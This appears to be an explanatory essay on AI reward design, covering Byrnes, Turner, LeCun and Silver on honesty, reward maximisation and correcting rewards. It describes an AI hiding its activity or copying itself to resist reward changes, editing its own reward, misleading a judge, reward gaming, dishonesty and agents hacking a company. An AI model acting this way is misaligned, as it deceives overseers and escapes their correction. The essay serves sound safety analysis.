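Raising the penalty makes the careful lie worse than honesty, but the very careful lie still earns more reward than honesty. Byrnes calls such rewards "behaviorist", meaning they depend only on what the agent visibly does and what happens in the world. A human conscience can also respond to thoughts, so a person may feel guilty about a lie that nobody will discover. Novelty bonuses aren't behaviorist either, since they depend on what the agent already knows, but they have nothing to do with honesty.

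Byrnes wants reward function design to become its own research field. Byrnes says that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning probably has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest is about how to maximise it. Neuroscientists also tend to study how the brain learns from rewards more than what it finds rewarding. Work on optimal rewards and reward shaping is a partial exception, but those researchers mostly ask which reward gets a task done, and hardly ever which would make an agent care about people.

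### Does the reward become the agent's goal?

These objections mostly assume that an agent will come to pursue whatever its reward measures. Alexander Turner's essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* rejects this assumption. Turner spent thousands of hours proving theorems about power-seeking, but later regarded that work as misdirected because it assumed that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers.

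PPO shows why the idea is doubtful. It makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected, but nothing in the procedure requires the agent to represent the reward or want more of it. Once training ends, the program may not calculate a reward at all. An agent punished for careless lies might simply develop a habit of honesty, particularly if it never tried a careful lie.

Metoyer's 2026 experiments support part of this reply. Agents that could reset their own needs earned about half the reward available from the best route through the task, but they also failed to do the task. An agent that doesn't maximise its reward can still behave badly, and its behaviour may be harder to predict from the reward. The agents were also small and couldn't reason about their own training, so the results are weak evidence about agents that can.

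Byrnes agrees that an agent's goals can differ from what its reward function rewards. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they expect to enjoy it and don't want to become addicted. Some people with alcoholism take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect changes their own reward function. This is wise from the person's point of view, but a designer would have reason to worry about an AI that edited its reward function to protect goals nobody had chosen.

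Turner's point applies less strongly to LeCun's design. LeCun's agent explicitly searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost, so the cost is its goal in a much more literal sense. The critic could still learn to predict that cost wrongly.

### Do language models already have the right concepts?

A language model has learned what people mean by deception and kindness before any reinforcement learning starts. A designer who begins with one can therefore describe the wanted behaviour in ordinary words, without having to connect a reward to a concept the agent hasn't learned yet.

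Byrnes accepts that language models differ from agents that learn from reward alone. During pretraining, a model learns to produce sentences like those it reads, so it picks up human ways of behaving without being rewarded for it. An agent that learns from reward alone would pick up much less from watching people. If it saw someone queue for ice cream, it would learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but it wouldn't come to want to wait its turn. In April 2025 Byrnes therefore took the apparent niceness of language models as some evidence that they really were nice.

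This reassurance weakens as reinforcement learning takes up more of a model's training. In April 2025, Byrnes thought that language models' abilities came overwhelmingly from pretraining, but already saw a small and growing amount of callous behaviour in models with more reinforcement learning. A reader commenting on Byrnes's December 2025 essay said that reinforcement learning is an increasingly large part of recent training, and that the reward often comes from a second language model that applies written principles.

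In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes expects the old failures to return in later kinds of AI because their rewards will be written in code, not natural language. But code can call a language model, as Motif's reward did in effect, and some recent evidence suggests that this helps. In the 2025 study of varied answers to maths problems, the model stopped padding its answers with nonsense once a second model judged the whole response, and the researchers didn't have to define nonsense. However, the model being judged couldn't deliberately search for text that would mislead the judge, and a more advanced one might be able to.

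How much this reply matters also depends on what kind of AI comes next. Byrnes and LeCun both expect advanced AI to rely less on language models. Byrnes wrote in December 2025 that language models couldn't found and run companies, and according to Dina, LeCun said in July 2026 that they would not reach real intelligence. Language models have improved so quickly that claims about their limits soon go out of date. If advanced AI is built on them, Byrnes's argument about agents that start without human concepts will apply to it less directly.

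### Can people correct the reward in time?

In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver responds to the standard worry that an AI asked to make as many paperclips as possible would cover the world in them. Silver suggests that an AI that responded to human distress would change its mixture of rewards as soon as its paperclips started to upset people, but adds that this would need an enormous amount of research. According to an article in The Decoder, Silver and Sutton also argue that agents acting in the real world could notice unintended consequences, and that slow processes such as medical studies would limit how fast anything could go wrong.

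A small 2026 experiment by Muslimani and colleagues suggests that feedback can help designers improve a reward, but the simulated spacecraft could not influence the people judging it.

Developers already correct agents by watching what they do, switching them off and changing the reward. Byrnes expects this to work until an AI can plan around it. Just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed brings lunch from home, an AI that expects people to change its reward could prepare by hiding what it is doing or copying itself elsewhere. Rewarding only short-term results would give it less reason to prepare. Google DeepMind researchers have worked on a method for this called MONA, which discourages long-term plans that people don't understand. Byrnes thinks the method gives up too much, because long-term planning is a large part of what would make such agents useful.

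A comment under *Reward Function Design* suggests an agent could treat its reward as uncertain evidence of what is valuable. It would then have a reason to avoid irreversible actions, since later evidence might show it was wrong. This would make correction easier, although the designer would still have to specify what the reward was evidence of.

The record so far is mixed. In 2025, Byrnes told a reader that he expected companies to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model very soon, without new ideas. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 without anyone telling them to. Hacking and lying are different failures, but more than a year of corrections had not made such agents reliable. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done what they were asked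 to do, and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them.

LeCun may be right that better containment would have prevented the attack. But containment limits what an agent can do, whatever its drives are, so its success would not be evidence that a fixed intrinsic cost could make an agent safe without containment.
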